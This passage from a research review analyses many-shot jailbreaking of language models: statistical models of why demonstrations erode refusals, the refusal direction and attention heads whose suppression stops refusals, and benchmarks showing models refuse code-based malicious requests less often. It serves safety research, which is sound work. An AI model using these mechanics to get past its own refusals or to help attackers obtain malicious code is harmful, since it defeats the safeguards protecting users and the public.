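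They also fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the tuning that made it a chat model. The tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn from examples, as one would expect if safety training mainly reduces $\lambda$. But this is inferred from the shape of a curve, and a model that learns in some other way might produce a similar one. Arora and colleagues cite work that likens in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, rather than to Bayesian updating.

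### Wolf's theorem on long enough prompts

Wei and colleagues built on an earlier, more general theorem from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023). That paper scores every sentence for some behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It splits a model into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, which makes up a share $\lambda$ of the model, and assumes that the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the ill-behaved part, the log-probability of each new sentence is on average more than $\beta$ higher under that part than under the other.

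The theorem then guarantees that some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. Its length, in sentences, is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

The formula is nearly the same as the one for demonstrations, but it rests on weaker assumptions. The prompt doesn't have to contain demonstrations, and both parts may react to context as long as a gap remains between them. Wolf and colleagues also extend the result to a gap that shrinks as a power of the prompt's length.

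The theorem proves that such a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved part of the model, and nobody knows how to extract that part from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from a copy of Llama 2 13B retrained to show the bad behaviour. The sampled text changed the original chat model's behaviour after about the three sentences that their fitted values predicted.

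Those values put $\ln(1/\lambda)$ between 18 and 30, so the ill-behaved share is between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. A few sentences could still overcome a share that small because $\beta$ was also large, between 5 and 20. The behaviours in these tests were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the numbers may not apply to requests for dangerous help. The stand-in also may not resemble any real part of the model.

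Wolf and colleagues found that the same method gave a $\beta$ about five times smaller for the model before its safety and chat training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in a prompt shifts the model further towards bad behaviour. If that is right, the increase in $\beta$ could partly offset the benefit of lowering $\lambda$. They present the conjecture as an open question, and it rests on two behaviours in one family of models.

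Another of their theorems helps explain how an invented history differs from a real conversation. When the model writes its own replies, each well-behaved reply counts as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh it. With an invented history, the user doesn't need this extra text.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues approached the question from the data. Instead of counting successful attacks, they took harmful responses that already existed and computed the probability that the model gave to them. The *negative log-likelihood* is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower value means a likelier response. A response with probability 37% has a value of 1, and a response with probability one in a million has a value of about 14. Averaged over many requests, the value followed a curve of the form

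$$\text{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. $C$ sets how unlikely the harmful response is to begin with, $\alpha$ sets how fast demonstrations change that, and $K$ is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses.

If $K=0$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $C=8$, the value reaches 1 at 64 demonstrations, since $8/\sqrt{64}=1$. With $C=16$, it takes 256. If $C$ stays at 8 but $\alpha$ falls to 0.25, it takes 4,096. Doubling $C$ therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, and halving $\alpha$ squares it. A developer who could lower $\alpha$ would gain far more than one who could only raise $C$, which is why defence researchers study so closely how fine-tuning affects each of them.

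A large $K$ would protect a model differently, by keeping the harmful response unlikely however long the prompt grew. This would match the levelling-off that Xhonneux and colleagues saw on Llama.

The power law doesn't fully fit the two-assistant argument. With a fixed $\Delta$, the negative log-likelihood should fall by about $\Delta$ with every demonstration, then flatten abruptly once the harmful distribution dominates. Under a power law with $K=0$, every doubling of $n$ shrinks the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion, so each extra demonstration adds less than the one before. Anil and colleagues saw the power-law pattern in all the models they compared, once there were enough demonstrations. This is compatible with the broad idea that examples shift the model between behaviours, but probably not with every demonstration providing equal evidence.

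They also fitted the curve to six harmless sets of questions on logic, trivia and common sense, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, and the same form fitted those too. If the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, it could be difficult to remove the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability. But the shared shape is only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

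One such process is simple averaging. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy model that summarises each demonstration as a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to answer the final request. As the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, the average varies less between prompts, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. They left it to future work to test whether real models do anything like this.

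The effect of model size is less settled than the main result suggests. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models started from a different point and also had larger values of $\alpha$, meaning they learned faster from demonstrations. An appendix to the same paper fits an alternative formula, in which size changes the level of the curve but not its exponent, to an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. This formula fitted two sets of harmless questions well but failed on questions testing for psychopathic traits. Larger models needed fewer demonstrations under either formula, but if size raises $\alpha$, the gap between small and large models widens as prompts get longer.

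### Why log-likelihood is not a success rate

Anil and colleagues used log-likelihood because it shows changes that don't appear in a success rate. A harmful answer can become a hundred times likelier and still be too rare to appear in a few hundred samples, but its negative log-likelihood falls by about 4.6. A developer can therefore fit the curve on short prompts and estimate how long a prompt must be for the attack to start working.

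Models with the same such average can have very different success rates. Suppose ten requests each have a one-word harmful answer. One model gives every harmful answer a probability of 37%, so its average is about 1. A second model gives nine of them a probability of 90% and the tenth about 0.01%, and its average is also about 1. If each model picks its words at random according to these probabilities, the first will give a harmful answer 37% of the time and the second 81%.

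Longer answers make the mismatch worse, because the calculation uses one particular wording and a model could comply in countless others. On requests for malicious help, the values that Anil and colleagues plotted run into the hundreds, so the chance of the model producing exactly that text was practically zero. Claude 2.0 still complied with many such requests in its own words. For long answers, the log-likelihood can show that demonstrations are making a model more likely to comply, but researchers still need sampled answers and a judge to find out how often it does.

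### Does the length of the prompt explain the effect?

Kim and colleagues offer a rival explanation, as they found that success depended mainly on the length of the prompt. They separated length from the number of examples by varying how long each example was, so that reaching the same maximum length took anywhere from 128 to 2,048 examples. The curves were broadly similar across six subjects, including cybersecurity. On the Llama models, meaningless filler text worked about as well as harmful examples.

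If these results hold generally, they are a serious problem for the two-assistant argument. A harmless question with an ordinary answer is about equally likely from either assistant, so it should multiply the odds by roughly 1 and barely change them. Meaningless text should have no more effect. Harmless examples might be slight evidence that the assistant answers everything, but meaningless text contains no answers, so it shouldn't provide even that evidence.

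The shape of the curves also fits both statistical accounts poorly. The argument from Bayes' rule and the power law both predict steady improvement for the attacker as the prompt gets longer, but success often rose at first, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues counted successes rather than measuring log-likelihood, but that difference alone doesn't explain why success would fall.

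The models' training may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaks. A model trained this way might treat a long run of harmful examples as a warning sign, which would explain why harmless text worked as well or better. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B before its chat tuning, they found the usual pattern, with harmful examples raising the success rate and the model holding up well against harmless ones. The instruction to comply in the main experiments may also have contributed.

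Other results are hard to explain by prompt length. Claude 2.0 copied the insults in the demonstrations that Anil and colleagues gave it. There is no obvious reason why a very long prompt would make a model rude to somebody who had asked an ordinary question, even if it might weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding refusals to an attack on Vicuna. Putting one demonstration of a refusal before ten harmful demonstrations cut the success rate from 87% to 59%, and putting two cut it to 56%, even though each addition made the prompt longer. These prompts were short, so the results are weak evidence about the much longer ones in which Kim and colleagues saw the strongest effect of length.

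An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying length and content independently. Researchers would prepare four kinds of prompt: harmful requests with compliant answers, the same requests with refusals, harmless questions with ordinary answers, and neutral text. They would test all four at several lengths, matching the token counts at each length and using the same neutral system message, with no instruction to comply. If length is the main cause, the attack success rate should rise with length for all four kinds. If the demonstrations work as evidence, it should rise for prompts with compliant answers, fall for those with refusals and stay roughly flat for the other two.

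The comparison between compliant answers and refusals would be the most informative, because the requests and length would be the same and only the assistant's behaviour would differ. The researchers would also need to record both log-likelihoods and judged answers, so that a disagreement couldn't come from the choice of measure. They should test a base model, a chat model made from it, and a version with extra training against many-shot attacks. If harmful examples lost their advantage only in the last model, the pattern on Llama would be a result of that training and not a general property of long prompts.

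## What demonstrations change inside the model

The statistical accounts describe how a model's output changes as demonstrations accumulate, but not which of its internal computations change. Researchers can study these computations in openly available models, where they can record every number the model calculates. Much of this work only observes a model during an attack. Some of it also changes something inside the model and checks whether the answers change, which gives much better evidence of a cause.

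### Activations and the refusal direction

At each of its layers, a language model calculates a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, for every token in the prompt. The weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the text, so the same request has different activations when different text comes before it. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's activations for the last token.

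Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3 8B has 32 of them in every layer. When a head processes a token, it gives a weight to that token and to each one before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $v_i$ is the information the head takes from it. In "Maria lost her keys", a head might put most of its weight on "Maria" when it processes "her".

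Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 2024 by subtracting a model's average activations for a set of harmless requests from its average for a set of harmful ones, as Yin, Han and Li (2026) explain in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction points along the first activation, and a request at (4, 3) lies further towards refusal than one at (2, 3).

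When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing, so the direction helps cause refusal. It appears most clearly in the middle layers. Later research describes refusal with several directions, and Yin and colleagues treat the single direction as a first approximation.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose that a prompt contains the words "teapot comet ladder teapot". A model with induction heads will probably write "comet" next, in three steps:

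1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's activations some information about the token before it. The activations for "comet" now include a trace of "teapot".
2. At the second "teapot", an induction head in a later layer gives most of its weight to any token that followed an earlier "teapot". Only "comet" fits.
3. The induction head copies "comet" forward, which makes it the likeliest next word.

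Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence even if it never appeared in training, because the words don't have to mean anything together. But demonstrations of compliance are each worded differently, so a head would have to match something more abstract, such as a request followed by a helpful reply. Some researchers suspect that induction heads do this looser matching too, and that they account for most in-context learning, though the evidence for large models is indirect.

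Anil and colleagues started from induction heads to develop a possible explanation of the power law. They worked out two cases of a toy model in which a single head does the averaging.

In the first case, the prompt repeats one thing exactly, and the attention head could be an induction head. Every repetition contributes the same information, but the head also puts some of its attention weight on a marker at the start of the text. After $n$ repetitions, the marker's share of the weight is $c/(n+c)$, where $c$ is a constant. With $c=4$, the marker gets half of the weight after 4 repetitions, 10% after 36 and 1% after 396. For large $n$, this share shrinks roughly as $1/n$, and so does the gap between the success rate and its limit.

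The second case is an ordinary few-shot prompt, where each demonstration contains the shared task plus details of its own. The head averages the demonstrations, so these details partly cancel out, and the remaining error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any one prompt. (Averaging over many prompts cancels most of that error too, giving the $1/n$ in the previous section.) This case resembles a jailbreak more closely, but Anil and colleagues base it on *task vectors* rather than an induction head. Earlier work found that a model can represent a task as one such vector, which is a single list of numbers.

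Anil and colleagues didn't test the toy model against real language models, and it can't explain everything they measured. Its exponents come from the arithmetic of averaging, so they would be the same for every model, but the exponents they measured in the Claude 2.0 family grew with model size.

Anil and colleagues gave a model invented dialogues with unfamiliar labels for the two speakers. As demonstrations accumulated, the model's activations for those labels came to resemble its activations for the real user and assistant labels. The model seems to infer each speaker's role from the context. This finding is observational, so the attack may not depend on the change in activations.

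### Drift away from refusal

As demonstrations accumulate, a model's activations for the same harmful request can move from a region linked to refusal into one linked to harmless requests. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports this shift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers mapped each model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations, using the two axes along which those activations varied most. The two kinds of prompt occupied different regions of the map. The researchers then plotted one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations.

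With one demonstration, the request was in the harmful region, where the models normally refuse. It moved progressively closer to the harmless side with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and was entirely on that side with 16.

Moving a request to the harmless side of the map doesn't guarantee that the model will answer it. On the map, 16 demonstrations moved a request all the way across, but even with 32, Qwen answered well under half of the HarmBench requests. (The paper gives 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another, apparently for the same test.) The comparison is rough because the map followed only one request.

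The map can't show what caused the movement either. A prompt with 16 demonstrations is much longer than the prompts used to make the map, and the researchers describe no comparison with 16 harmless demonstrations or 16 refusals. Kim and colleagues found that long prompts can weaken refusals almost regardless of what the prompts contain, so length could produce a similar movement.

The researchers recorded these activations without changing them, so they didn't test whether the drift makes the model comply. It plausibly does. They note that such axes often align with a model's internal safety direction, and Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the refusal direction stops refusals.

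### The comparison with fine-tuning

The same researchers interpret the drift as an implicit form of fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning on harmful answers would adjust the model's weights after each example to make that answer more likely. They argue that demonstrations in a prompt shift the activations in nearly the same way, although the weights don't change and the effect ends with the prompt.

Part of the argument is exact algebra. Each layer multiplies the output of its attention heads by a table of fixed weights, $W$. Let $a$ be that output without some piece of the context, and let $\Delta a$ be what the piece adds. Then

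$$W(a+\Delta a)=\left(W+\frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a$$

One can always describe the effect of context as a change to the weights that would give the same result with the old activations. For example, a weight of 2 times an activation of 3 gives 6. If the context raises the activation to 4, the result is 8, and a weight of 8/3 would have given the same result with the old activation. This is true of any context, including a cake recipe, so it doesn't show that harmful demonstrations act like harmful training.

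To connect the two, the researchers use a *first-order approximation*, which replaces a curve with a straight line that touches it. For example, $(1+x)^2$ is approximately $1+2x$. At $x=0.01$ the approximation gives 1.02 and the true value is 1.0201, but at $x=1$ it gives 3 and the true value is 4. For the activations $Z$ of a request $x$, the approximation is

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla Z(x)\,\nabla L_i$$

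$L_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in demonstration $i$, and $\nabla L_i$ measures how it changes with each weight. $\nabla Z(x)$ measures how the request's activations change with each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. Under this formula, every demonstration shifts the activations in the same direction as a small amount of fine-tuning on that demonstration would.

The formula assumes that demonstrations act like a training step and describes what would follow. Earlier theoretical work supports that assumption, and some of it showed that simplified attention layers can carry out such steps. The approximation is also reliable only for small changes, whereas the observed drift was large enough to cross the map.

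Dividing by $N$ is also a problem because it turns the sum into an average. If the demonstrations are similar, 16 of them should move the activations about as far as one does, unless $\eta$ grows with the number of demonstrations. But the researchers want to explain why 16 demonstrations move the request much further than one.

Implicit fine-tuning is a reasonable but so far untested hypothesis about the drift. A direct test would compare the drift with the activations of a model actually fine-tuned on the same examples, and the paper reports no such comparison. The researchers do report that a single refusal demonstration can restore refusals, which fits their account, but the demonstration changes the activations only indirectly, through the prompt. They also acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of how models are built and trained.

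### Attention moving off the request

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured how much attention a model gives to the harmful request itself. For every head in four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they divided the attention on the request during an attack by the attention on it without one. A value of 0.5 means the attack halved the attention on the request.

Their clearest figures are for GCG, the attack that appends an optimised string. In Gemma 2 9B, the median value across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the optimisation. They report the same pattern for demonstrations, but the evidence is thinner. Memory limits restricted them to eight demonstrations per prompt. Demonstrations also have no optimisation process to follow, so the researchers replaced varying shares of the demonstration text with a placeholder. As more of the real text remained, the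 attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention.

A request inevitably loses some attention as the prompt gets longer, because each head's weights add up to 1. If a head spread its attention evenly over a 2,000-token prompt, a 20-token request would get 1% of it, whatever the rest of the prompt contained. Replacing text instead of deleting it should avoid much of this problem by keeping the prompt about as long. But any readable text might attract more attention than a row of placeholders, and Hu and colleagues describe no test with harmless dialogues.

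Hu and colleagues intervened on attention by making the models concentrate it on fewer tokens. On jailbreak prompts that had all worked before, the success rate fell to between 28% and 75%, depending on the model. This is evidence that the distribution of attention affects whether a jailbreak works, but the prompts came from four attack methods, only one of which used demonstrations. They also point out that attention might have concentrated on the text around the request. In that case, the attack would have failed because the model lost track of the request. The models also chose their words partly at random, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try without any intervention.

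### Heads that still register harm

Yin and colleagues calculated how much individual attention heads contribute to the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the models refused, and the same harmful requests inside prompts that jailbroke them. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded only 378 qualifying pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The main analysis pools the attacks, which included many-shot jailbreaking, GCG and two other methods.

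Of the 416 attention heads examined in Llama 3, 21 contributed less to refusal under attack and 17 contributed more. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless requests and changed little. The weakened heads were mostly in early layers and the strengthened ones in middle layers. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off for a meaningful change. A slightly stricter cut-off gives 7 weakened and 8 strengthened heads, and a slightly looser one gives 45 and 51.

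Yin and colleagues then tested whether the weakened heads matter by suppressing some of them while giving the models harmful requests without a jailbreak. Suppressing eight heads raised the share of requests answered from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. When about 20 randomly chosen heads were suppressed instead, the shares were only 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few particular heads is therefore enough to stop these models refusing most of these requests. This is the strongest causal evidence in the studies discussed here, but as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that real attacks work only through those heads.

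Suppressing the strengthened heads during successful attacks reduced the average strength of the refusal signal in the middle layers by 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so these heads help sustain the signal. But the paper reports that the attacks weaken the signal even when these heads are left alone, by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3.

Yin and colleagues also separated the effect of the request's own words from that of the surrounding text. The request's words affected the weakened and strengthened heads about equally. The surrounding text pushed the weakened heads below their usual level for harmless prompts and the strengthened heads above theirs. If attacks only drew attention away from the request, the surrounding text should have left the weakened heads near their usual level. On these two models, attack text therefore seems to actively suppress the refusal signal as well as distract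 from the request. They calculated this from recorded activations and did not test it by intervening in the models.

These results can fit with the drift study, even though they show signs of harm inside the model and the drift study found a request on the harmless side of a map. A position on the map combines contributions from many heads. Suppose that early heads contribute 6 to refusal and middle heads 4, and that the model refuses when the total is above 5. If an attack changes these contributions to −2 and 5, the total falls from 10 to 3 and the model complies, although the middle heads signal harm more strongly than before.

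A developer could use the surviving signal to detect a jailbreak while the model is complying with it. Yin and colleagues built a detector that needs no training. It combines the activations that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, taken from the strengthened heads and others. They tested it on ten public datasets and scored it from 0 to 1, with missed harmful prompts and false alarms both lowering the score. With Llama 3 8B, the detector averaged 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, and 0.797 when the model's own refusals were counted as detections. With Llama 2 7B, the detector scored only 0.752.

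Running such a detector requires access to the model's activations, which customers who use a commercial model over the internet don't have. The datasets also mix many kinds of prompt, so the scores don't show how well the detector would catch an attack made of demonstrations.

### Code requests and larger models

None of these studies reports its internal measurements separately for attack code. Their sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, include some about hacking and cybercrime, but the results combine these with requests on every other subject.

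The models were also small. Hu and colleagues intervened on models with up to 9 billion weights, and Yin and colleagues on models with up to 8 billion. Yin and colleagues also ran their detector on models with up to 27 billion weights, and their preliminary check on Llama 3 70B yielded few successful attacks to analyse. The drift paper tests only the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because outsiders can't record those models' activations. This work doesn't show whether the leading models of 2026 behave the same way internally.

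Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing clearly harmful requests, such as one for bomb instructions, with clearly harmless ones, such as one for a recipe. Authorised testers and intruders can need the same exploit, so requests for attack code might start closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance than other harmful requests do, and fewer demonstrations might be enough to move them across it. To test this, researchers would need to measure where legitimate and malicious versions of the same security task lie before any demonstrations are added.

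## Willingness and competence in writing attack code

A model that agrees to write attack code may still write code that fails. Demonstrations could change how often the model agrees, how good its code is, or both. *Willingness* is whether a model complies with a request, and *competence* is whether the code it then writes works. The chance that a request produces working attack code is the product of two probabilities:

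$$P(\text{working code})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{code works}\mid\text{model complies})$$

Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests for attack code, and 20% of the code it writes works. Then 2% of requests produce working code. If demonstrations raise compliance to 50% and the same share of the code works, that figure rises to 10%. The table adds two other cases, also with invented numbers.

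| Effect of the demonstrations | Complies | Works, if it complies | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Model more willing | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model more willing, but code worse | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Model no more willing, but code better | 10% | 60% | 6% |

A study that counted only refusals would report a fivefold increase in the third row, even though the attacker gains nothing there, and no change in the fourth row despite the attacker's large gain.

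A model's competence can also appear to change when its ability hasn't. Suppose a model answers 100 simple requests out of 1,000 and gets 20 right. With demonstrations in the prompt, it also answers 400 harder requests and gets 20 of those (5%) right. It now produces 40 working programs from 500 answers, so its apparent competence has fallen from 20% to 8%, although it is as good at each request as before. Multiplying the new compliance rate of 50% by the old success rate of 20% would have predicted 100 working programs from the 1,000 requests.

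### Refusals in malicious-code benchmarks

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 11 language models would comply with 473 requests for malicious code. The models were released between 2022 and 2024 and included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several Llama models. Some requests, called *text-to-code*, described a program in English and asked the model to write it. The others, called *code-to-code*, supplied malicious code and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate the code into another programming language.

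| Type of request | Number of requests | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | 282 | 40.36% |
| Code-to-code, all | 191 | 11.52% |
| Code-to-code, completion | 100 | 15.36% |
| Code-to-code, translation | 91 | 7.29% |
| All requests | 473 | 28.71% |

The overall refusal rate of 28.71% depends on how many requests of each type the researchers included. With equal numbers of text-to-code and code-to-code requests, it would have been about 26%. The difference between the two types is more informative, and it appeared in all 11 models. GPT-4 refused 53.9% of the text-to-code requests but only 8.9% of the code-to-code ones.

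GPT-4 also acted as the judge, labelling each answer as a refusal, compliance or unclear. Two of the researchers checked 269 of its labels by hand. Of the 195 answers that GPT-4 had counted as compliance, they considered 27 unclear, and some of these contained only meaningless fragments of malicious code. So about one in seven "compliant" answers in the sample may have been of little use. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether any of the code compiled or ran, so their benchmark measures willingness and provides almost no evidence of competence.

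Other benchmarks give different refusal rates, but comparing them is risky. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code requests, which ranged from 100 to 12,662 prompts and used different malware categories, tasks and judges. None reported a standard measure of how well several judges agreed on its refusal labels. For these reasons, Young and Moody chose not to pool the refusal rates into one average. The collections also rarely cover attacks on firmware, hardware, connected devices or software supply chains, so even a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with those attacks.

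### Why models refused less when the prompt contained code

Chen and colleagues point out that the public datasets developers use to teach models human preferences are almost entirely in natural language. A model trained on such data might learn to recognise a harmful purpose in an English sentence but not in a page of code. Such a gap in safety training is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't examine the 11 models' training data or retrain a model to see whether the gap closed.

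They also suggest that understanding code takes more of a model's effort, which leaves less attention for safety, and that long inputs make this worse. As evidence, they give figures for prompts of different lengths, which for completion requests drop from 65.68% under 500 tokens to zero above 2,500.

However, these figures are probably each length's share of all refusals rather than refusal rates, because the six for completion add up to 100%, and so do the six for translation. If so, short prompts could dominate because there were more of them. For two of the longer ranges in translation, the paper also gives the share of prompts. Prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the total but 22% of the refusals, and those of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens made up 5% of the total but 10% of the refusals. On this reading, models refused these longer prompts almost twice as often as the average translation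 prompt, which is the opposite of the claimed trend, although the numbers are small.

The wording of the requests may explain part of the gap between text and code. Models refused 60.80% of the English requests that named the malicious behaviour, but only 28.43% of those that described what the program should do without using such terms. A request to complete or translate a file may also contain few of these terms outside the code itself. If so, it is fairer to compare the 28.43% with the 11.52% for code, a gap of about 17 percentage points instead of 29.

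The remaining 100 text-to-code requests included a jailbreak, which might also have distorted the average, but excluding them raises the text-to-code refusal rate only slightly, to about 42.7%.

Some of the gap could also come from the tasks themselves. In most of the completion requests, the missing part averaged 3.8 lines. The judge counted any completion as compliance, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves, because they completed a malicious program. A person who asks for a translation already has the whole program, so the model's answer usually gives them less than a program written from scratch would. This doesn't make the compliance harmless, but a model could treat these requests differently for reasons other than failing to recognise malicious code.

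Specialised training on code doesn't have a clear effect on willingness either. CodeLlama 13B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, refused 30.66% of all requests, compared with 48.84% for Llama 2 13B. But DeepSeek-Coder 7B, also specialised for code, had the second-highest refusal rate of the 11 models.

In a code-to-code request, the user gives the model malicious code to work on. This differs from an in-context attack because the prompt doesn't have to show an assistant complying with anything. The low refusal rate of 11.52% is therefore evidence about how models handle code as input, but it doesn't show that demonstrations would lower refusals in the same way.

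### Separating code from knowledge

A benchmark can also give a misleading picture of willingness if it combines requests for malicious programs with requests for explanations of how attacks work. If a model refuses 90% of requests for explanations and 30% of requests for code, its overall refusal rate would be 60% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each and 78% on one with four explanation requests for every code request, although the model behaves the same way in both.

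Young and Moody sorted the requests in their prompt bank by giving 3,133 prompts from four public benchmarks to five models, each from a different company. Each model labelled every prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and Young and Moody used the majority label. After a final quality check, they kept 1,554 code requests and a comparison set of 388 knowledge requests.

The five judges gave the same label to 69.3% of the prompts. The researchers summarise the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

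$$\kappa=\frac{\bar{P}-\bar{P}_e}{1-\bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the average share of pairs of judges that agree on a prompt, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. If 95% of pairs agreed and 60% would agree by chance, kappa would be $0.35/0.40=0.875$. The actual value was 0.876, which is high and shows that the distinction is clear enough for different models to apply consistently. All five models could still share the same mistakes.

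The paper also reports that every prompt reached a majority, but five votes between two labels always produce a majority.

The prompt bank doesn't test whether models treat the two kinds of request differently. In their review, Young and Moody cite their unpublished benchmark, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but far fewer of the code requests. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. If this result holds up, these models were more willing to help with requests for output that is more immediately usable. But the knowledge requests in the prompt bank all came from AdvBench, whereas the code requests came from all four sources. If the unpublished benchmark used these sets, some of the gap could come from differences in subject or wording.

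### Four examples and the quality of exploit code

In *Reading between the Lines*, Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether examples improve models' competence. They measured how well nine models turn English descriptions into *shellcode*, the low-level instructions that an exploit loads into a vulnerable program, often to open a command line on the target machine. They assembled 2,167 pairs of descriptions and code from real shellcodes and an existing dataset. Each pair covers a small step, often a single instruction, so a model could do well without being able to find a vulnerability or build a complete exploit.

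They fine-tuned six of the models on the task. They prompted the other three, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and StableCode, either with no examples or with four correct translations drawn at random from the training data. These three each had about 3 to 7 billion weights.

Security professionals often leave out details they consider obvious. For example, a description might mention "the result" of an earlier step without saying where the program stored it. The researchers therefore also tested prompts that described one or two earlier steps, which sometimes supplied the missing detail and sometimes were unrelated. Unlike the four examples, these descriptions didn't include finished code.

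The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference code, first with no examples and then with four.

| Earlier steps included | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | StableCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 → 34.2 | 32.1 → 32.1 | 10.9 → 20.2 |
| One, related | 41.0 → 28.6 | 30.7 → 23.7 | 12.4 → 14.7 |
| Two, related | 40.5 → 39.9 | 34.9 → 41.0 | 11.5 → 22.9 |
| One, unrelated | 5.7 → 8.4 | 5.3 → 17.4 | 1.7 → 5.5 |
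| Two, unrelated | 4.6 → 5.2 | 3.6 → 21.6 | 0.4 → 4.4 |

Four examples helped StableCode, the smallest of the three, in every setting. They had mixed effects on Qwen2.5-Coder and made DeepSeek-Coder worse unless the earlier steps were unrelated. These effects were much less regular than the rise in compliance with harmful requests in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, so although examples can increase willingness, they don't necessarily improve competence.

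The models also made poor use of context. When the prompt had no examples, adding related earlier steps changed their scores by less than 3 percentage points, even though those steps contained details the models needed. Unrelated steps lowered the scores drastically, and four examples recovered only part of the loss. *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research with six models, had concluded that unnecessary context did no harm. The newer results contradict this for the prompted models and for the best fine-tuned model, CodeT5+, whose score fell from 59.4% to 45.4% with one unrelated step.

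The prompted models may have lost less ability than the drop in exact matches suggests. With one unrelated earlier step, DeepSeek-Coder's exact matches fell from 39.7% to 5.7%, but its score on a looser measure based on matching words fell only from 61 to 52. It may often have written the right instruction along with unwanted code for the earlier step. The answer would still be wrong, but because the model misunderstood what to translate rather than how to translate it.

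Exact matching can also reject correct code, because different instructions can have the same effect. Improta and colleagues therefore used a tool called ACCA, which checks whether the generated code follows the language's grammar and then compares its behaviour with that of the reference code. The comparison uses *symbolic execution*, which works through a program with symbols in place of particular values. If both programs leave the processor and memory in the same state along every possible path, ACCA classes them as equivalent. In earlier research, its results correlated closely with human judgments (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

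The results were similar by this measure. CodeT5+ got 59.35% of the descriptions right with no context, while DeepSeek-Coder got about 40% to 42% without examples, whether or not it had related context. CodeT5+ has only 220 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as DeepSeek-Coder, but it was trained on 770 pairs for the test without context. For this specialised task, a small amount of training improved competence more than putting four examples in the prompt.

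These results measure ability in security testing, not refusal. Improta and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot partly because those tools' safeguards would have blocked offensive code, and they didn't report refusals by the models they did test. A refusal would have counted as a wrong answer, but each step was so small that refusals were probably rare.

The three prompted models were also small and compressed to run on modest hardware. The researchers defend their choice by citing a benchmark of ordinary programming, where a version of DeepSeek-Coder about five times larger scored only 3% higher on average. That result is weak evidence of how well larger models write exploits, and even weaker evidence for the leading models of 2026.

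### From compliance to code that runs

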